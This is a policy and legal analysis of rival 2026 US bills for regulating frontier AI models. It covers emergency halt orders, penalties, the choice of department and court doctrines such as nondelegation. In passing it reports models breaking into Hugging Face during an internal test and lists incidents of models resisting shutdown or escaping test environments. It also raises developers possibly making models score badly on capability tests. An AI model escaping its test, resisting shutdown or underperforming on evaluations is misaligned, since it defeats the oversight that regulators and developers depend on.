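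Suppose a model is almost certain to bring benefits worth $50 billion, but could help somebody release a pathogen that kills a million people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the harm would be $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, because the expected harm is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 100, because the expected harm is $100 billion. Assessors have no record of past AI-assisted pandemics to help them choose between those probabilities, so two competent IVOs could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

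The bill doesn't set the value of a life or the period over which to count benefits. It also leaves open whether to count a benefit that a rival's model would provide anyway. The under secretary could settle some of this in the minimum requirements for assessments. Whatever the under secretary doesn't settle will be left to a private firm that the developer hired.

Another weakness is that the test compares total benefits with total harms, so the model in the example with $10 billion of expected harm passes even if a $1 million safeguard would halve that harm. The test also tolerates more danger as models become more useful. A model with $5 trillion in expected benefits would pass with a one in three chance of killing a million people, which the sponsors surely do not intend. Requiring developers to adopt every safeguard worth its cost would address the first problem, and a fixed ceiling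 on risk would address the second.

There is a reasonable case for a broad standard that counts benefits, because one that ignored them might block a model that could save many lives. Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard without writing a specific testing method into law. In a June 2026 document on the forerunner bill, Lori Trahan's office (2026) argued that IVOs are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", but being agile does not show that they can replace the government's own expertise.

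### An emergency order, day by day

The secretary may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply only to certain users or functions, or only until the developer installs a particular safeguard. This would give officials the middle option that Rasser found missing in June. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

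The word "imminent" may limit the secretary's power less than it seems to, because the bill defines the phrase it appears in as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the catastrophe is years away, so the secretary could act quite early if the definition is read literally. Fathom evidently reads the power more narrowly, and a court might too.

Suppose an IVO decides on March 1, 2029 that a very large developer's model can help outsiders make a biological weapon and that its safeguards do not work. The following could then happen.

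| Date | Step | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | The IVO refers the case to the secretary | 72 hours after its determination |
| March 5 | The secretary serves a provisional order | Lasts up to 45 days, to April 19 |
| March 8 | The secretary sends the order to Congress | 3 days after issuing it |
| March 9 | The developer applies for a hearing | 10 days after service, so by March 15 |
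| April 8 | The secretary decides the outcome of the hearing | 30 days after the application |
| April 10 | The secretary issues a final order | Before the provisional order lapses, now on April 15, a week after the decision |
| July 9 | The final order lapses | 90 days after issue, unless the secretary renews it |

The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before March 5. If there were no time for that, the secretary would have to explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards. In this example, the model would be restricted for 126 days. The secretary could then renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that point.

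A developer that ignored the order for all 126 days would owe up to $1.26 billion for a single continuing violation, at $10 million a day. A company at the bottom of the top tier, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum penalty would exceed its revenue for the period. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might treat the penalty as a business expense. Its executives would have another reason to comply, because willful violation carries up to ten years in prison.

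At the hearing, the secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it, a term the bill does not define. The secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary chooses, may conduct the hearing, so the official who issued the order decides whether it was justified. Such a hearing is still more than Lutnick offered Anthropic in June. The secretary must also state in each order what would end it, and must respond within 14 days when a developer asks to have it lifted.

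A developer can challenge a final order only in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., with an appeal to the circuit court there. The judge asks whether the order was "arbitrary" or "capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Roughly, the judge upholds the order if the secretary gave a reasoned explanation that the evidence supports, even if the judge would have decided differently. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

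Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse, a court may never rule on whether the evidence justified it. The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models would have fallen well within the time a provisional order can last. The secretary could not, however, issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

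The secretary has even more freedom on technical evidence. Before making the finding for a final order, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the secretary has published. But the July text does not require the secretary to publish any methods, and a secretary who publishes none does not have to prepare an assessment. The secretary must consult the under secretary, who is the department's head of AI security, but could still halt a model against that official's advice. The secretary could also leave an IVO's referral unanswered, because the bill sets no deadline for responding and does not require the secretary to act.

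The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would probably not rule out a repeat of June entirely. A future secretary could again cite the risk of a model reaching foreign military intelligence, and a judge would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was still a "substantial part" of the reason.

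### From CAISI to a new office

The June draft set out these powers differently. Obernolte and Trahan published the 269-page Great American AI Act for comment on June 4. It would have established CAISI in law, which FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted had never been done. According to a summary from Trahan's office, CAISI would have evaluated models, written voluntary standards, received incident reports and licensed the IVOs, under a director chosen by the secretary. The summary lists no power to halt a model, and its deadline for reporting most incidents is 15 days, compared with 72 hours in the July bill.

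Seven weeks later, the bill included an emergency power and did not mention CAISI. The sponsors have not tied that power to particular events, but OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach and the order against Anthropic both came during those seven weeks.

Committee boundaries may explain why CAISI disappeared. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split up the draft because, as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Separately, in June the House Science Committee (2026) had prepared text to create a Center for AI Security and Innovation in Commerce, overseen by the under secretary for standards and innovation. A later version from the committee, marked H.R. 9363, gives the under secretary three months to appoint the center's director.

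If Congress passed both bills, CAISI's testers would answer to one under secretary and a different under secretary would be the regulator. Only the secretary would oversee both. The separation could help CAISI get access to models, because developers hand them over voluntarily and may share less with a body that can also punish them. But the July text does not require the new under secretary to consult CAISI or use its results, so the people who know most about a model could have no say in regulating it.

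The LessWrong post objects to how little the bill says about the new office. A single line in the definitions creates it, with no budget or special hiring powers. The secretary alone appoints its head, whereas the president nominates and the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries, which raises a constitutional question. The post suggests that the under secretary title may be a drafting quirk, since the duties belonged to CAISI's director in June. It also doubts that a new office would improve on CAISI, which it considers neglected and short of talent. One line is too little for an office that would carry most of the bill's duties, but the sponsors could add the missing provisions without changing the rest of the design.

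Supporters have said more about the audits. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Purser cited its auditing provisions and its narrower limits on state law, but asked for further improvements. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticized the June draft, came out in favor of the bill in August, and Trahan credited the group's feedback, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, gave a mixed assessment in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

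Another LessWrong post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace: The FRONTIER Act*, regrets that the July bill drops the June draft's whistleblower protections. The bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially to the under secretary, but it does not stop a company from firing an employee who does so. This weakens the reporting system, because employees will often be the only people outside management who know something has gone wrong.

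### The November revision

Overriding state law has been the most disputed part of the plan. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The July bill narrowed the override to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, but set no end date. Its targets included the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

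Trahan's revision, which she summarized on November 19, would override only state laws that protect the public less than the bill does. The bill text had not been released a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the revised version still puts a new regulator in Commerce, relies on IVOs and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

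Trahan may have lost her Republican partner over the change. As of December 4, Obernolte had not formally signed on to the revised bill, though Trahan said they were still talking. In September he had hoped for a November hearing on the July version and a December floor vote on a combined package. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

The revision would also limit the harm a weak under secretary could do. Under the July text, states could not impose stricter duties of their own in the areas the bill covers, even if the under secretary's office wrote lax rules or missed its deadlines. The revision would make the federal rules a floor, so a state such as California or New York could add stricter duties.

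## Which departments do the rival US bills choose, and what powers do they grant?

By early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act had at least seven competitors, including a discussion draft and an outline. Most also rely on the Department of Commerce. One splits the work between Commerce and the NSA, one assigns it to Homeland Security, and one assigns it to Energy.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Department | Who tests | Does release need approval? | Who can halt a model | Status, December 2026 |
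|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Commerce | Licensed private IVOs | No | Secretary of commerce | In House committee; Trahan has outlined a revision |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Commerce | IVOs | Yes | Commerce | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Commerce | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the secretary can block a release | Secretary of commerce | Discussion draft |
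| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Commerce, with the NSA | NSA | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | NSA, in effect, before release | In House committees since November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Homeland Security | No testing program | No | Homeland Security, after an incident | In House committee since July |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy | Energy, with outside assessors where feasible | The developer must take part in testing, but there is no pass mark | Nobody | In Senate committee since September 2025 |
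| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (R) | Commerce | No testing program | No | Nobody | Introduced in the House |
| Cantwell framework | Cantwell (D) | Commerce, through NIST | Government and independent experts | An audit must come first | Not specified | Outline |

The FRONTIER Act and the other formally introduced bills will expire in early January 2027 unless they become law. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto would take 67 Senate votes. Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back, and lawmakers still have no clear consensus on which ideas could go into a final law, according to Associated Press' *Beyond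 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Senate negotiators also have a draft that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The override may be the biggest obstacle to passing it. MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

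### Approval and inspection in Commerce

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act as part of a package of AI safety measures, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, developers would need approval from a new Commerce Department regulator before releasing an advanced model. IVOs would test the models, as in the FRONTIER Act.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can go on sale unless the secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk and issues an order. An ordinary licensing scheme keeps a model off the market until an official approves it. An understaffed regulator would therefore probably fail to stop some risky models under FRONTIER, and would probably delay approvals under MONITOR.

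Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, likewise argues that the administration's steps since April 2026 amount to a licensing regime, despite the wording of the June 2 executive order. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request gives this view some support. A statutory license would be stricter than the current arrangement, but it could be fairer to the companies if Congress included published criteria and a right of appeal, which they now lack.

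According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues that federal rules are needed because voluntary promises will not last. Companies and countries are under pressure to build powerful systems faster than their rivals, he says, so a company that puts safety first risks falling behind. This is a good argument for binding rules of almost any kind. Requiring approval before release needs the further argument that some harms come too soon after a release for an emergency order to prevent them. The clearest example is a model whose developer publishes the weights. An order can stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it cannot recall those already downloaded.

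The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Schiff (2026) wrote in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that truly independent monitors inside the companies were one of the most promising suggestions. Democratic Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the bill on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three Commerce bills that would let the government block a model.

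The evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. Internal use matters because a company can use a powerful model for its own research months before any customer sees it. But the models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an internal test, so even this review might have come too late to prevent the breach. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would probably have given Hugging Face a claim against OpenAI.

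SAFE also differs from its rivals on the pace of development. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as enough authority to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

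The limits would be hard to set well. Suppose CAISI let a company double its training computation every year. If better methods tripled what each operation achieved over the same year, the company's effective computation would grow sixfold (2 × 3), even though it had obeyed the rule. A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but it would need an agreed way to score them, and a company near the limit would have a reason to make its model do badly on the test. The draft's wording also seems to let companies specify the limits themselves, at least at first.

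The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is narrower and would only direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. Its sponsors present it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The two proposals fit together because any sensible limit would first require this kind of monitoring.

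Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on April 1, 2027, they would start on October 1, 2028, about five weeks before a presidential election. A new administration could then inherit the evaluators before they had finished many tests. The secretary's emergency power, however, would begin almost immediately. For a year and a half, the secretary could halt a model but would have no evaluators in the companies and no binding standards to compare the model with. Officials were in roughly that position in June 2026. The sponsors could reduce this problem by starting incident reports and access for evaluators first, since neither depends on finished standards.

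Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would make CAISI a regulator as well as a tester, so it would rely less on developers' goodwill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the proposal as a floor that states can build on. Beyer says in the same release that the sponsors are still asking experts and the relevant committees for advice, so the details may change.

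Two more proposals would give Commerce less power. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would have Commerce decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks. Developers of those models would have seven days to report events such as stolen weights or a model's attempt to resist shutdown. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror, a Texas newspaper. The bill gives Commerce no power to halt anything. Congress may benefit most, because it would hear of a serious incident even if the department took no action.

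Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-part framework on October 7. Under it, NIST would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of human control and escapes from test environments. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check that a developer met the standards before release, according to MeriTalk. Cantwell chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025 and could chair it again in January, so her framework may matter more than some finished bills.

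### The NSA and Homeland Security

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and the NSA would examine the models. Developers would have to hand over each covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

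The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review, as MeriTalk describes it, would not cover models escaping their developers' control. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, which comes close to an approval requirement.

The NSA would have 30 days to answer a developer that submitted a model, with a possible extension of 30 more. If the government had not finished by then, the developer could release the model anyway.

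Automatic release protects developers from a regulator that never decides. That danger is real after June 2026, when nobody at Anthropic could know how long the controls would last. But automatic release also lets a model through when the agency lacks the staff or tests to review it in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, whose main requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. If the NSA had no reliable way to measure how much a model helps with a radiological weapon, the review period would end while its staff developed a test. Congress could let the agency ask a judge for more time when it has found a specific danger, which would still protect developers from an endless review.

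Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Clearances matter most for weapons, because an evaluator who isn't allowed to know a weapons secret cannot easily judge whether a model has revealed it. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on IVOs, so these private assessors would need clearances, or their tests in this area would be weaker.

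The bill would in effect make the voluntary reviews in the June 2 executive order mandatory and put Commerce in charge of the rules. It would also give power over commercial releases to the NSA, which has its own use for these models. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, and a model that finds such flaws is more useful to it if few others have one. Anthropic has its own reason to worry, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the company clashed with earlier in 2026.

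The AI Kill Switch Act comes from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran. It would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, with rules due 90 days after enactment. This resembles the full-shutdown requirement in California's S.B. 1047. Companies would report incidents to the department within 15 days. After consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, the department could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for the same offense.

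The bill covers a system only if it meets two financial tests. Training must have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Computing tends to get cheaper, so if a competitor built an equally capable system two years later, its training might cost too little for the bill to cover it. The revenue test is a bigger problem for new models. If the $500 million must come from one particular model, the bill would not cover that model at release, and its developer might replace it before it had a full year of sales.

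Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, but on a plain reading, the bill would not have let the department issue an order in that case. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that occur outside structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors could fix this by covering any test that affects outside computers.

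Lieu wanted the bill passed before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January. Moran backs both this bill and the incident-reporting one, which send reports to different departments. If Congress passed both along with the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a single accident on June 1 could require a report to the new under secretary in Commerce by June 4, another to the secretary of commerce by June 8, and a third to Homeland Security by June 16. One report that all the agencies could read would serve the same purpose.

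### Testing in the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give the secretary of energy 90 days to set up a program that tests systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the code, training data, model weights and design details. No developer could release a covered system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

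The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would have the Department of Energy test an advanced AI system and send its developer a formal report on the system's risks and possible safeguards. A developer that had cooperated fully could then release the system, even if the report was alarming. The bill contains no safety criteria that a system must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it did.

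The department could still delay a release in practice. The bill does not define how much a developer must do to count as taking part, and it sets no deadline for the tests. A secretary who wanted to hold a model back could keep asking for information, and the developer would risk at least $1 million a day by releasing the model anyway. This is worse than an explicit veto because the secretary would not have to give reasons.

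The definitions are also broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that wrote 200 words when its operator asked for 100 would literally qualify. This breadth would matter a great deal if such incidents could stop a release, but it does less harm here because they mainly determine what the program collects data on. The secretary could propose a new definition of the systems that the bill covers, which would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. That process is slow, but it allows the threshold to be lowered, which the FRONTIER Act's under secretary could not do.

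The bill's testing program is meant to prepare for a later law and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licenses, monitoring of computing hardware or a new agency. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, up to nationalization. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), praises these requirements for addressing superintelligence seriously and pushing Congress to act. MIRI wants much stricter limits on AI development.

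Gathering evidence before making rules was an attractive approach in 2025, but the drawbacks of waiting have grown each year. If the bill passed on March 1, 2027, the plan would arrive in late February 2028, and Congress would then have to pass a second law before the government could refuse a release. Companies have already disclosed the kind of incident that the program was supposed to investigate.

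The main argument for choosing Energy is its national laboratories, although the bill never mentions them. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design nuclear weapons, and the laboratory system runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The laboratories employ many scientists cleared for nuclear secrets. The bill calls for classified tests and for red teams (testers who act as attackers) that match the skill of sophisticated malicious actors. A laboratory that guards weapon designs is also a more natural place to keep a copy of a company's model weights than an office that mostly writes standards.

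This case is strongest for nuclear and other weapons risks, where secrecy is unavoidable. It is weaker for jailbreaks and deception by models, and for deciding whether to stop a product, which is a regulator's job rather than a laboratory's. Congress could use the laboratories without putting the Energy Department in charge. FedScoop reported that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had Energy, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up a shared testbed for evaluating AI systems.

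### Why do so many bills choose Commerce?

Six of the eight proposals in the table give Commerce, or a unit inside it, a central role. So does a draft that Anthropic, the company that suffered most from Commerce's power in June, has shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let Commerce halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and would bar every other agency from suspending one.

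The best-documented reason for choosing Commerce is that it already houses CAISI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), CAISI would be the lead administrator of the June draft's safety rules, with authorized funding of $100 million a year compared with $15 million now. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the proposal to establish CAISI in law followed recommendations from an earlier bipartisan House task force that Obernolte led. Cantwell's choice of NIST and SAFE's reliance on CAISI fit the same explanation. It is less convincing for the July FRONTIER Act, which does not mention CAISI.

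The White House's March 2026 policy framework also said that Congress should "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as IAPP's *A View from DC* notes. A sponsor who wanted the president's signature therefore had a reason to use an existing department, although the framework favored agencies with expertise in particular sectors and did not single out Commerce. It is reasonable to infer that the warning influenced the sponsors. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, disregarded it with a bill to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he will revive the bill in January.

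Commerce is the only department that has forced frontier models offline, which it did through export controls. But its order against Anthropic can't explain why Obernolte and Trahan originally chose Commerce, because they published their draft on June 4, eight days before the order. The order may still have influenced the emergency power that the sponsors added in July.

Committee membership may also lead sponsors to choose Commerce. A committee gains influence when a department it oversees gains power, so its members have some reason to prefer that department. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles many AI bills. Cantwell, who chose NIST, leads her party on the Senate Commerce Committee. The sponsors of the June draft clearly had committees in mind too when they split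 it into 11 bills, though none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena.

The split shows that jurisdiction affected how the sponsors packaged their proposals, but not that it determined which department they chose, and some evidence suggests it did not. The House committee's remit covers energy as well as commerce, so its members would not obviously lose control by choosing the Energy Department. In the Senate, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives all its powers to Energy but was still referred to the Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists that referral as the bill's latest action.

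Committee jurisdiction may better explain why the FRONTIER Act gives power to a new under secretary rather than to CAISI. The House Science Committee oversees CAISI, and the sponsors may have wanted to avoid that committee. If so, they only partly succeeded, because the House referred the act to it as well as to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The new Congress could change these incentives. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker in January, said in October that he had not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, as Lau and colleagues report. If a select committee took over the drafting, its members would have less reason to favor the department that their old committee oversees, and Commerce's claim would depend more on CAISI.

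## What limits do US courts place on such a delegation?

If Commerce ordered a company to withdraw a model, the company could argue in court that Congress gave away too much of its own power, that Congress never clearly granted this particular power, that officials misread the statute, or that the official who issued the order was not validly appointed. Careful drafting can answer all four arguments. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does this well for emergency orders but less well for the new under secretary.

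### Nondelegation: has Congress given enough guidance?

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may not pass it on. Congress may give an agency discretion in carrying out a law, as long as the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court adopted this test in 1928 and has struck down statutes for excessive delegation only twice, both times in 1935. One statute let the president ban the transport of petroleum products without stating when or why he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for industries across the country, with almost no standards.

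The latest major case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A 1996 law makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The law sets no maximum, and the challengers argued that a power to raise money needs a numerical limit. The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. The law called for "sufficient" contributions, which Kagan read to mean that the agency must raise enough to fund the program but no more than it needs.

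The U.S. House bill requires a developer's risk mitigation to be "adequate to ensure" that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard would almost certainly survive a challenge to the delegation. The Supreme Court has upheld instructions to regulate in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates and to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". The bill is more specific than these, because it defines catastrophic risk by deaths and dollar losses and covers only models above a computing threshold. It doesn't set the value of a life, but the air quality law left regulators a similar choice.

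A challenger would reply that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power, a principle the Court accepts. The bill leaves the regulator and the IVOs to decide how many expected deaths to tolerate for a given benefit, which is arguably the central policy decision about frontier AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who dissented in 2025 with two colleagues, argued in an earlier case that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and delegate only the details, a test the bill could fail.

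Scholars disagree about how likely such a change is. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), describes the nondelegation doctrine as "remarkably lax" and finds that hopes for its revival were again disappointed. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that no precedent stops the Court from striking down a law in a future case. A post for the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that lower courts may make more use of the idea that Congress's guidance should be proportionate to the power it delegates. But Gorsuch would need two more votes. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, an obvious candidate, joined the majority and wrote that the doctrine has an even smaller role in national security. The government would surely describe a case about biological weapons as a national security case.

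Kagan's reading of "sufficient" could also limit the regulator. If courts read "adequate" the same way, the under secretary could not demand much more mitigation than is needed to pass the bill's balancing test. A rule requiring every safeguard worth its cost would fix a weakness in that test, but it might then exceed the statute. Sponsors who want that rule should write it into the bill.

A related doctrine limits delegation to private bodies such as IVOs. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices for a government agency to approve or reject. The 2025 decision confirmed that private parties may advise if an agency has the final say, even if the agency nearly always agrees with them. IVOs fit this pattern under the July text because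 they recommend fixes and refer emergencies to the secretary. If Congress made their recommendations binding, it should require an official to approve each one. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubts that this doctrine exists.

### Major questions: can old statutes reach AI models?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not allow it to force a nationwide move away from coal.

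The major questions doctrine affects how judges read a statute, so Congress can satisfy it by writing clearly. Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) therefore overstates the danger to Congress in warning that the doctrine might defeat any effort by Congress or the White House to regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act grants its emergency power outright, in terms that could hardly be clearer.

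Older laws are much more vulnerable to legal challenge. *Constitutional Collision*, by the law firm MBHB, gives the example of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which a court might hesitate to apply to a tool built last year. Old statutes routinely cover new products, however, so a law's age isn't decisive. Judges are more likely to object when an agency uses familiar wording to claim a new kind of power.

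On February 20, 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency law does not authorize tariffs. The law lets the president "regulate" importation after declaring a national emergency, and the government had collected more than $200 billion from tariffs President Trump imposed under it. Chief Justice John Roberts considered it significant that no earlier president had used the law for tariffs in half a century. He also rejected an exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes, reasoning that emergency powers tend to encourage emergencies.

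Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of Roberts's opinion. Kagan, Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, without the doctrine. The three dissenters would have made an exception to the doctrine for foreign affairs. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine looks more tenuous than before.

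These votes matter for export law, which Commerce stretched to cover chatbots in June 2026. A challenger could argue, as Roberts did about tariffs, that nobody had used the power this way before. But Roberts relied heavily on the Constitution giving Congress alone the power to tax, and he accepted that Congress may want the president to have wide latitude in many national security matters. No clear majority supports applying the major questions doctrine to export controls. A challenger would probably do better to use Kagan's method and argue that ordinary readers would not expect "export" and "technology" to cover a customer in Ohio typing a question into a website.

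The FRONTIER Act would go further than the doctrine. To keep its emergency procedure exclusive, it would bar courts from reading any other law as authorizing a restriction on the same ground, unless that law expressly refers to the bill's emergency section. A developer facing such a restriction could sue to block it. Because this clear-statement rule would be set by statute, it would apply to these orders even if the Court changed or abandoned its own.

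### Loper Bright: who decides what the statute means?

For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's reading counts only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), illustrates the change with a case about electric motors. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would probably compare the two definitions and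 choose the better one.

Congress can still give the choice to an agency if it does so expressly. The table applies the paper's reasoning to four ways of defining a frontier model. The first is hypothetical. The others come from a 2024 draft of California's S.B. 1047, Executive Order 14110 and the FRONTIER Act, each treated as if it were a federal statute.

| Wording | Who decides which models it covers | Prospects in court |
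|---|---|---|
| "A highly capable general-purpose model", with no mention of an agency | The judge | The agency must persuade the judge that its reading is the best one |
| A model likely to match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, with no mention of who sets each year's figure | Unclear | The agency must show that Congress implied a power to set the figure |
| Commerce shall define the technical conditions and update them regularly | Commerce | Strong for a new computing threshold, weaker for a switch to a very different test |
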